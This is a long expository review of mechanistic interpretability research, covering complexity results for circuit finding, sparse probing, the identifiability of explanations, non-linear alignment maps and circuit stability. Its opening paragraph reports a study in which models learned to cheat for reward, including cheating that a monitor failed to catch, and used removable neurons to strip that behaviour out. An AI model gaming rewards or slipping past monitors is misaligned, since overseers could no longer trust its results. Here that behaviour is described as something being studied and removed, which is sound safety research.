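In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to behaviour instead of knowledge, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They added removable neurons to finished models and trained them further on tasks where the models could earn a reward by cheating. Only the removable neurons learned from the cheating that a monitor caught. Deleting these neurons afterwards largely removed the cheating, including kinds that the monitor could not detect. But the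 models often did worse at the intended task than models trained in other ways, perhaps because some useful skills had also ended up in the deleted neurons. Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence that absorption explained the success.

Gradient routing avoids one difficulty of searching for tacit knowledge, which is that no activation may stand for it. The method confines whatever the chosen examples teach to a module, so a skill can end up there even without such an activation. But the module then holds what the network learned from a kind of training data, which is not always the same as a concept. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible if an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, as knowledge of biology does with the knowledge needed for biological weapons.

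Developers also have to choose the concept before the training that teaches it. Adding neurons to a finished model, as Ward and colleagues did, localizes only what the model learns afterward and leaves its existing knowledge where it was. Absorption reduces the number of labels needed, but someone still has to supply some. That is feasible for Spanish or virology, but researchers still lack reliable examples of strategic deception.

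## How much computation each version of the problem takes

Even with perfect labels, some searches would take too long to finish. Adolfi and colleagues worked out which ones, and their results are the most direct formal evidence on whether locating a concept is as hard as explaining the network. The simplest kind of locating is easy and most circuit searches are hard, but a small change to the task can make an easy search hard.

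### Polynomial time, NP and the level above

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it needs at most some fixed power of the problem's size n in steps, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that needs n² steps takes four times as long when n doubles, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes twice as long when n grows by just 1. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding a solution takes much longer. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is an example. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would lead to one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved this.

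The level above NP, written Σ₂ᵖ, contains problems of the form "is there an x that works for every y?" Even checking a proposed x can be hard, because there may be too many y's to try. Looking for a chess move that works against every reply is a small example.

### One neuron at a time

The easy problem is to find gnostic neurons. Someone supplies a set X of inputs that contain the concept, a set Y of inputs that don't, a threshold t and a number k. The task is to find at least k neurons whose activation is t or higher on every input in X and below t on every input in Y, or to report that the network doesn't have that many. The algorithm has three steps:

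1. Run the network on every input in X and Y, and record all the activations.
2. For each neuron, check whether it is on the right side of the threshold every time.
3. Return the neurons that pass, if there are at least k of them.

Suppose X contains 1,000 French passages, Y contains 1,000 passages in other languages, and the network is GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. If we record one activation per neuron for each passage, the search takes 2,000 forward passes and about 614 million comparisons, which are trivial for a computer. A network with more neurons would need no more passages, though each forward pass would take longer. The search takes so little computation because each neuron can be tested independently of the others.

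The user has to supply the threshold, but this is a minor limitation because the recorded activations show whether a suitable one exists. A neuron has one exactly when its lowest activation on X is above its highest activation on Y. Requiring a perfect record is a bigger problem, since one mislabelled passage can disqualify a good neuron. The search is still fast if some mistakes are allowed, because one can sort each neuron's 2,000 activations and pick the threshold that makes the fewest errors.

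The result covers only concepts that have a neuron of their own, which excludes *a* in the two-neuron network and many concepts in superposition.

Adolfi and colleagues note that the problem stays tractable if each neuron must also affect the network's behaviour. If 20 neurons pass the threshold test, ablating each in turn on all 2,000 passages takes another 40,000 forward passes. Ablating all 307,200 neurons this way would take about 614 million passes. That is a great deal of computation, but it stays polynomial as long as the candidates are single neurons.

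### Sets of neurons

Three of the hard problems involve searching for a small set of neurons that changes the output on a given input:

- **Ablation:** find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output.
- **Clamping:** find at most u neurons that change the output when one fixes them all at a chosen value.
- **Patching:** find at most u neurons such that copying their activations from input y, while all other neurons keep their activations from input x, produces the output for y.

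Adolfi and colleagues prove that all three are NP-complete. Checking a proposed set takes only a few forward passes, but the effect of removing a neuron can depend on which others are missing. In the small network with a backup neuron, removing either neuron changed nothing, but removing both changed the output. A search therefore has to consider sets of neurons, and a layer of 768 neurons has about 1.9 × 10²² sets of ten. Checking all of them at a million per second would take nearly 600 million years.

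A large number of candidates doesn't prove that a problem is hard, because a clever algorithm might avoid trying them all. The proof works by hiding a known hard problem inside a network. Given a list of 1,000 people and who knows whom, finding ten people who all know each other is an instance of the clique problem, which is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues translate it into clamping with a network that has

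- one neuron per person, which is off for the given input;
- one neuron per acquaintance, which turns on only if the neurons for both people are on;
- an output neuron, which turns on if at least 45 acquaintance neurons are on.

Ten people who all know each other form 45 pairs of acquaintances. If at most ten neurons can be clamped to 1, and the output neuron can't be one of them, the only way to turn on the output is to clamp the neurons for ten such people. A fast algorithm for finding which neurons to clamp would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly.

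This network has only one hidden layer, so restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't make it easy. Requiring the set to be small helps only to a limited extent. Trying all 294,528 pairs in a layer of 768 neurons is feasible, but each neuron added to the set multiplies the number of candidates by roughly the layer's size divided by the set's size. Under a standard conjecture, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of fast approximation, including fast algorithms guaranteed to come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set.

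### Circuits that work on every input

A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output without the others. Finding one within a given size limit is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must work on all possible inputs.

The two-neuron network shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Its output is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, which equals 2b. If we remove neuron 2, the output is just a + b:

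| a | b | Full network | Neuron 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who tests only the first and last inputs will conclude that neuron 1 is a sufficient circuit. Checking the other two is easy here, but a network with 100 binary inputs has about 10³⁰ input combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between testing some inputs and testing all of them partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on one data set but not on other inputs.

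In practice, researchers can efficiently translate any NP-complete problem into satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Good solvers for satisfiability often handle large instances, even though the problem is hard in general. No such efficient translation exists for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ turn out to be the same.

The main results are as follows.

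| What to find or decide | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that pass a threshold test for a concept | Polynomial time | Open |
| A small set to ablate, clamp or patch | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| A small sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Whether the output survives removing any k neurons from a region | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
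| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | Polynomial time | Open |

(A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete one with "yes" and "no" swapped.)

The test for surviving removals is more practical than it looks in the table, because the time grows exponentially only with the size of the region. Someone who suspects that a concept has backups among 20 particular neurons can try every subset of those neurons, roughly one million in total.

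These results support the view that locating a concept is easier than explaining the network, but the comparison is somewhat uneven. In the easy problem, each neuron qualifies separately, while in the hard ones a small set of neurons has to work together. Finding the smallest set of neurons that controls "French" is also a way of locating a concept, and it is NP-complete. Finding a sufficient circuit is easy if its size doesn't matter, because the whole network is one. Even a small sufficient circuit shows only where the computation happens, and someone still has to work out what algorithm it runs.

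### Networks with loops

Older work on brains found even harder problems. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) studied circuits of on-off neurons that can send signals back to earlier neurons. They proved that deciding whether the output neuron will ever turn on is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes both NP and Σ₂ᵖ.

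A circuit with a loop can run for a very long time. A circuit of 100 on-off neurons has about 10³⁰ possible states, and its output may turn on only after it has gone through a huge number of them. Finding the smallest set of neurons that preserves a behaviour is at least as hard as simulating such a circuit, and so is finding the neurons that every such set must include. Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy proved in 2019 that these searches are NP-hard.

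A feed-forward network produces its output in one pass, so this extra difficulty doesn't arise. The contrast shows that the computation needed to understand a network can come from running it as well as from the number of its parts.

### Choosing several neurons to predict a concept

Sparse probing means finding the k neurons that together best predict a concept, a task between locating a single neuron and locating a circuit. It involves no interventions, but it is hard for the same reason as ablation.

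Statisticians call this best-subset selection. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, studied a version of it that translates directly. Let A be a table of activations with one row per example and one column per neuron, and let y be the list of labels. The task is to find weights w that satisfy

‖Aw − y‖ ≤ ε

with as few non-zero weights as possible. This is NP-hard in general.

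The task is easy without the limit on the number of neurons. Fitting a direction to all 768 neurons of a layer by least squares takes about 1.2 billion multiplications for 2,000 examples, or about a second on an ordinary laptop. A difference of means takes about 1.5 million additions. If the task is instead to find the best ten neurons, there are 1.9 × 10²² possible sets, although the answer contains far less information than a full set of weights.

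Ranking neurons one by one can miss the best set. Suppose a and b are unrelated concepts, and

- neuron 1 = a + 2b
- neuron 2 = 2b
- neuron 3 = a plus a little noise.

Neuron 3 is the best single predictor of *a*, but neuron 1 minus neuron 2 equals *a* exactly. Neuron 2 is unrelated to *a* by itself, so ranking the neurons by how well each one predicts *a* will put it last. Gurnee and colleagues' shortcut would discard neuron 2 at the first step, because its average activation is about the same with and without *a*.

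Allowing approximate solutions doesn't make the problem easy in general. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2015) assumes that some k columns predict the target perfectly and lets the algorithm choose many more than k. Even then, under a standard hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a set that predicts the target reasonably well.

The problem may be easier on real data. *The Dantzig selector* describes a simple optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Its solution comes close to selecting the best subset when the columns in any small group are nearly at right angles to each other. This guarantee holds even if there are far more columns than examples. In a neural network, the activations of many neurons rise and fall together, so the condition may fail. The method could still find a useful subset, but there would be no guarantee that it was the best.

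### How far the hardness results apply

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but training on text or pictures would not produce the clique network. Trained networks could have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. For example, a search has more chances to find a circuit if the network contains many copies of it, although each copy is then a competing explanation. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against such a structure, because researchers' fast methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

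The proofs are also about multi-layer perceptrons, in which every neuron in one layer can feed every neuron in the next. They are relevant to language models because transformers contain such blocks. But researchers often search through components larger than neurons, such as whole layers. This leaves fewer candidates to test, but it locates the concept less precisely. Twelve layers, for example, have only 4,095 non-empty subsets, so researchers can test them all.

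The open question about finding neurons that match a concept on all inputs matters more for the comparison with explaining. The fast algorithm finds neurons that match the concept on 2,000 labelled passages, but they may not match it on others. Ruling out exceptions would require a rule that decides, for every possible input, whether the concept is present, and a proof that the neuron always agrees with that rule. This looks much harder than matching labelled examples, even for a single neuron. The formal gap between easy locating and hard explaining is therefore clearest when the standard for locating is fairly weak.

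### Settling for one essential neuron

Adolfi and colleagues get around the hard problems by searching for a quasi-minimal circuit. This circuit must reproduce the network's output on the given inputs and contain at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. It may also contain any number of useless neurons.

Finding such a circuit takes a form of binary search. Suppose a network has eight neurons and needs both neuron 3 and neuron 6 to work. If we remove the neurons one at a time, in order, the network works before the first removal and fails after the last, so one of the removals must switch it from working to failing.

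1. Remove neurons 1–4. The circuit fails, so the switch comes earlier.
2. Remove only neurons 1 and 2. The circuit works, so the switch comes later.
3. Remove neurons 1–3. The circuit fails.

After three checks, we have a circuit of neurons 3–8, with neuron 3 as a breaking point. The same method takes 19 checks for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. But the circuit in the example has six neurons when two would be enough, and the search doesn't show that neuron 6 also matters. Removing neurons in a better order would help, and researchers can use gradients to guess which to remove first.

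This may explain the mixed results of ACDC, a well-known method introduced by Conmy and colleagues in 2023. ACDC goes through a network's connections and removes each one whose removal barely changes the behaviour. Since it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can resemble minimal circuits on the tested inputs but contain unnecessary parts and fail on other inputs.

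### Circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what stronger guarantees cost. They use a toy network of six components with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The components combine by exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. Depending on what "minimal" means, the network has different minimal circuits.

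| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | v₁ |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ fails if only v₂ or only v₃ is removed, but it works if both are removed. A search that tries one removal at a time therefore cannot find that v₁ alone works.

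For n components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about log n checks. Finding a locally minimal one can take about n² checks, because removing one component may make it possible to remove another. With 1,000 components, that is about ten checks for a quasi-minimal circuit and up to about a million for a locally minimal one. If adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a single sweep of n checks is enough to guarantee the stronger property, subset-minimality. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, since v₁ works alone but fails when v₂ is added.

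Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter check can guarantee the property. An ordinary check compares the circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs, with the other components set to zero or to their averages. The stricter check uses a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a continuous range of inputs. The check places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, and the verifier proves that their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other for every small change to the given inputs and every value of the removed components within a set range. The guarantee holds only if that range is at least as wide as the range of inputs and a further technical condition is met.

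Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest possible circuit using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the behaviour. Any working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. In the network with a backup neuron, the only blocking set is the pair of neurons, so the smallest circuit is either neuron alone. In larger networks, choosing the fewest components that cover every blocking set is itself NP-hard, but existing solvers can often do it. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some runs, the simpler sweep had already found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

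The verification was tested on four image networks. The table compares ordinary sampling with a method that proves the circuit's accuracy for all small changes to the inputs.

| Data | Time, sampling | Time, proof | Size, sampling | Size, proof | Sampled circuits that hold up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
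| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the circuits from the proof-based search held up, and they were only slightly larger than the others. That most of the sampled circuits failed is a warning about ordinary methods, since the test allowed only small changes to familiar inputs. But the proofs took between 2,000 and 18,000 times as long, on networks tiny enough for current verifiers. They also cover only the neighbourhood of the chosen inputs, which is much less than the all-inputs guarantee that makes the sufficient-circuit problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete. (*Certified Circuits* (2026) pursues another kind of guarantee, that a circuit will stay the same if one changes some of the examples.)

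### Faster estimates

For large language models, most researchers give up guarantees and look for cheaper ways to estimate what an intervention would do. Patching 10,000 connections one by one takes 10,000 forward passes for each pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation:

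estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per observation, according to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

The estimate can be badly wrong if the network's response is nonlinear. Suppose the output is ReLU(h − 1), and patching raises h from 0.5 to 3. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at h = 0.5 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path from 0.5 to 3. The gradient is 0 for the first fifth of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, which is correct. In practice, researchers average the gradient at only a few points along the path.

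*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this refinement to locate a single concept, animacy, the distinction between living things and objects. The gradient method only proposes a circuit. Further tests check whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary, how it compares with random connections, whether it is stable across samples, and whether it transfers to related tasks. This approach is sensible because testing one proposed circuit takes far less computation than searching through all possible circuits.

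The test results still depend on how one removes the rest of the network. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that the ranking of methods can reverse depending on whether the removed activations are replaced with zeros, averages or activations from other inputs. It therefore reports several scores.

Other new methods avoid patching during the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes ACC++, which traces how information flows through attention heads in one forward pass. Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, records activations and uses regression to predict each component from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. On a benchmark of 16 artificial cases and one real task, its circuits were about as accurate as those from the gradient methods and took a fraction of the computation. The savings depend on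 how many places in the model one includes, because the regression's computation grows roughly with the square of that number.

Yin and colleagues' formulas also allow a direct comparison between locating and mapping connections. Let M be the number of examples, D the number of SAE features in a layer, and ε the allowed error in the optimisation. Finding a sparse set of features that predicts a target, such as a concept's label, has a cost that grows as

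M·D / √ε.

Finding which features in one layer predict each feature in another has a cost that grows as

M·D² / √ε.

With 16,384 features per layer, mapping a pair of layers takes about 16,384 times as much computation as locating one target, if the other factors are equal. Both are feasible because the penalty replaces the NP-hard search for the smallest set of features with a much easier problem.

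CircuitLasso finds connections by observing which features vary together, so correlated concepts can cause errors, as they can with a difference of means. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks guarantees offered by methods that search directly for a subset of connections that preserves the model's behaviour.

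## Whether the tests single out one location

A search for a concept or a circuit usually finds a candidate, but a different search might find another that passes the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under stated assumptions, the data allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They count two explanations as rivals if both are meant to explain the same behaviour in the same way but differ in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out.

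### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, A and B. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

For the "where-then-what" strategy, they listed every possible circuit and ran each one without the rest of the network. Eighty-five circuits got every answer right. They then interpreted each of these layer by layer, looking for a logic gate, such as "A or B", that matched each neuron's activations. A circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total across the 85 circuits.

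There are so many interpretations partly because a gate has two values and an activation can be any number, so someone has to choose a threshold. In another XOR network, one neuron in the first hidden layer represents "not both A and B" if the threshold is −0.003, and "neither A nor B" if it is 0.321. The interpretation of later neurons depends on that choice, which multiplies the possibilities.

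For the "what-then-where" strategy, the researchers started from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that A or B is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether A is true without B, or B without A. The researchers searched all groups of neurons for ones that could carry the intermediate steps, and kept the mappings from steps to neurons that had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found 159 mappings, not counting any that a broader mapping already covered, and each algorithm had at least one.

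So neither strategy gives a unique answer, whether we start from a known algorithm and look for its location or start from a known circuit and work out what it computes.

The tests can still single out one location for a concept when the network as a whole has many explanations. For the second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain complexity. Four of them fitted the network, with twelve mappings in total, so the network has at least twelve explanations. All twelve place "A and B" (or its negation) in the same neuron, so someone looking only for "A and B" would get one answer. "A or B" can go in either of two other neurons, which seem to be copies.

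### More neurons, more tasks

The number of explanations rises steeply with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the team tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

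Learning several tasks at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as networks learned more logic gates in parallel, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. The team had expected a fall, since a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these results how many explanations a language model would have.

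Training the networks for longer did not narrow the explanations to one. Even networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

To test something larger, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three. They could not list the circuits of the whole network, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its small last part. Each of these can be joined to the complete first part, so the full network has at least 3,209 working circuits. However, these circuits differ only in the last few layers, so the result doesn't show that the larger layers also have many rival circuits.

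### Rival circuits in language models

Results from toy networks may not carry over to language models, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Two studies from 2026 looked for alternative locations in language models.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence.

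Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance, even though most of the other circuit's connections remained, so the two are not simply spare copies of each other. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections, and could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three.

They conclude that the model supports the task through many mechanisms at once, and that these share few connections. They may be right, but GPT-2 has more than 30,000 connections of this kind, and the test requires only a choice between two names. A search with so much freedom might assemble a circuit that can do the task but that the intact model doesn't rely on. Such a circuit would resemble the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found with activation swaps.

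*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) follows up a demonstration in which researchers at the company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model correctly answered "Scar", but when they removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Yavuz used smaller models and similar questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step ("France"). This made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

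Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For 17 of the 28 questions, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is only suggestive. The true number of alternatives may also be higher, because neurons outside the chosen 12 could form more groups.

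Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass several tests without carrying the concept. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from a question about a different city had almost no effect either. Their activations barely changed from one question to the next, so they could hardly have carried information about Paris in particular.

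### Matching any network to any algorithm

These counts depend on which locations a search may consider. An alignment map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, and the searcher assigns the algorithm's variables to some of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any one-to-one map is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs.

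The network with two neurons shows how this is possible. It outputs 2b and makes no use of the property "exactly one of a and b". But we can write an algorithm that does use it:

1. Set v to 1 if exactly one of a and b is present, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Output 2 if v differs from a, and 0 if they are the same.

This always gives 2b, because v differs from a exactly when b is present. To "find" v in the network, we number the four inputs and choose a map that writes this number into both new coordinates:

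| Input | Activations | New coordinates | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only b | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Only a | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 |
| Both | (2, 0) | (3, 3) | 0 |

We then call the first coordinate the location of v. Suppose the base input has neither concept and the source has only a. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (2, 0), which no input produces. The algorithm takes v = 1 from the source and a = 0 from the base, so it predicts an output of 2. We have not yet assigned activations to (2, 0), so we can pick some that make the network output 2, such as (7, 5). If we do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, using different activations each time, the IIA is 100%, but only because we wrote the algorithm's answers into the map.

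The general proof works the same way, under five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** One can number the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- **Enough room.** The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and one to spare in every layer.
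- **A correct network.** The network performs the task.

The first two assumptions let every new coordinate identify the whole input, since there are more real numbers than inputs. Any coordinate can then serve as the location of any variable. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist for the mixed pairs, like (7, 5) above. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for language models, though some outputs may be unreachable in models with very large vocabularies.

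A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so the researchers also trained small reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They tested these on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order in which the names appear. The IIA reached 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they break its last assumption, so this result goes beyond the proof.

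The difference between layers also disappeared with more flexible maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, which Geiger and colleagues had used to introduce DAS, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. For an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, however, the IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too small.

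### What the restriction to linear maps assumes

Restricting the search to linear maps removes this trick. Once we choose a direction, it determines the activations after every swap, so we can't pick them one at a time to suit the algorithm. In the two-neuron network, no single direction gets more than 8 of the 16 swaps right for v, and a swap that changes nothing would also get 8. For b, which the network does use, only the direction (1, −1) gets all 16 right.

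In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, and came close to perfect only at the end. The IIA of the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training, so the IIA of linear maps is more informative about what the model has learned.

Even so, a linear map can pass the tests without finding a unique or genuine location. In the three-neuron network from Makelov and colleagues, two different directions pass the same swap tests. DAS also beat chance on random networks with very wide layers. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw linear maps score higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps can learn part of the task too.

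The restriction is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. The evidence for this is mixed. Other researchers have found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear search can still find the plane that contains a circle, but it will miss a concept that no linear subspace isolates. Nobody knows in advance which concepts are like this, though the missing carry in addition might be one.

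The dilemma in the paper's title is that a search limited to linear maps may miss concepts that are in the network, while a search that allows any map can find concepts that aren't, and there is no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. The same problem arose in the debate over how powerful probes should be, which, as Sutter and colleagues point out, researchers never settled.

One way forward is to test maps on unfamiliar cases, because a map that has merely memorised the right answers should fail, whether or not it is linear. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the IIA was low. The new cases have to be quite different from the training cases, because the same kind of map worked well on new sentences with familiar names.

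Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. An early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend a causal version of the theory and argue that which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. The failure on new names supports their argument, since it exposed a flaw that could not be seen from the IIA on familiar names.

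### Circuits that change with the examples

A search can also return different locations when its examples change. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed this for concept directions, and it happens with circuits too.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three standard language tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new data sets by drawing at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit using each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.799. Circuits in the Llama models were less stable than those in GPT-2.

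Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Even when the team measured a connection's effect exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. Fast gradient-based estimates varied more, with a standard deviation often above the mean. The choice of settings also mattered. For one task, a variant of the method found a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086.

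Unstable results do not prove that a network has several equally good circuits, because more examples or better estimates might lead the searches to the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues make this distinction, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resampled data sets is above 0.8.

A model may use different circuits for different examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found using variants of the same task can overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples, which suggests that the model uses more than one mechanism. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise finds distinct circuits for different sentence templates and recommends searching with each template separately. The paper's method was at least as stable as a leading gradient method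 when the examples changed within a template.

In other cases, the difference is superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits for copying token sequences, taken from five Pythia models. The circuits looked different depending on whether the tokens were common or rare. But each worked about as well on the other kinds of token, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. The same tests can detect separate mechanisms, as they did in small models trained to use two.

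Testing each circuit on the other's examples is therefore more informative than counting shared connections. The results also depend on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP blocks, are consistent across examples but similar for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. So a researcher may have to choose between a location that is stable across examples and one that is specific to the concept.

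### Certificates of stability

*Certified Circuits* introduces a way to guarantee that a circuit will survive small changes to the examples. It works with any search method:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p, and search for a circuit with the rest.
2. Repeat this many times, typically 1,000.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits. Exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. If neither is true, treat it as undecided and leave it out.

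The components that pass are then guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay in the circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

The main image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. With p = 0.9, it would cover five, but each search would use only about a tenth of the examples. For large data sets, the method can guarantee stability against up to 59 changes.

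Leaving out the undecided components also made the circuits smaller. In GPT-2, certified circuits for the task with Mary and John were as accurate as ordinary ones but needed 12.9% of the connections, compared with 30%. For the class "digital watch" in an image classifier, the neurons the method left out responded mainly to things that often appear alongside watches, such as hands and wrists.

The gains in accuracy on images are harder to interpret. On a set of especially difficult pictures, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

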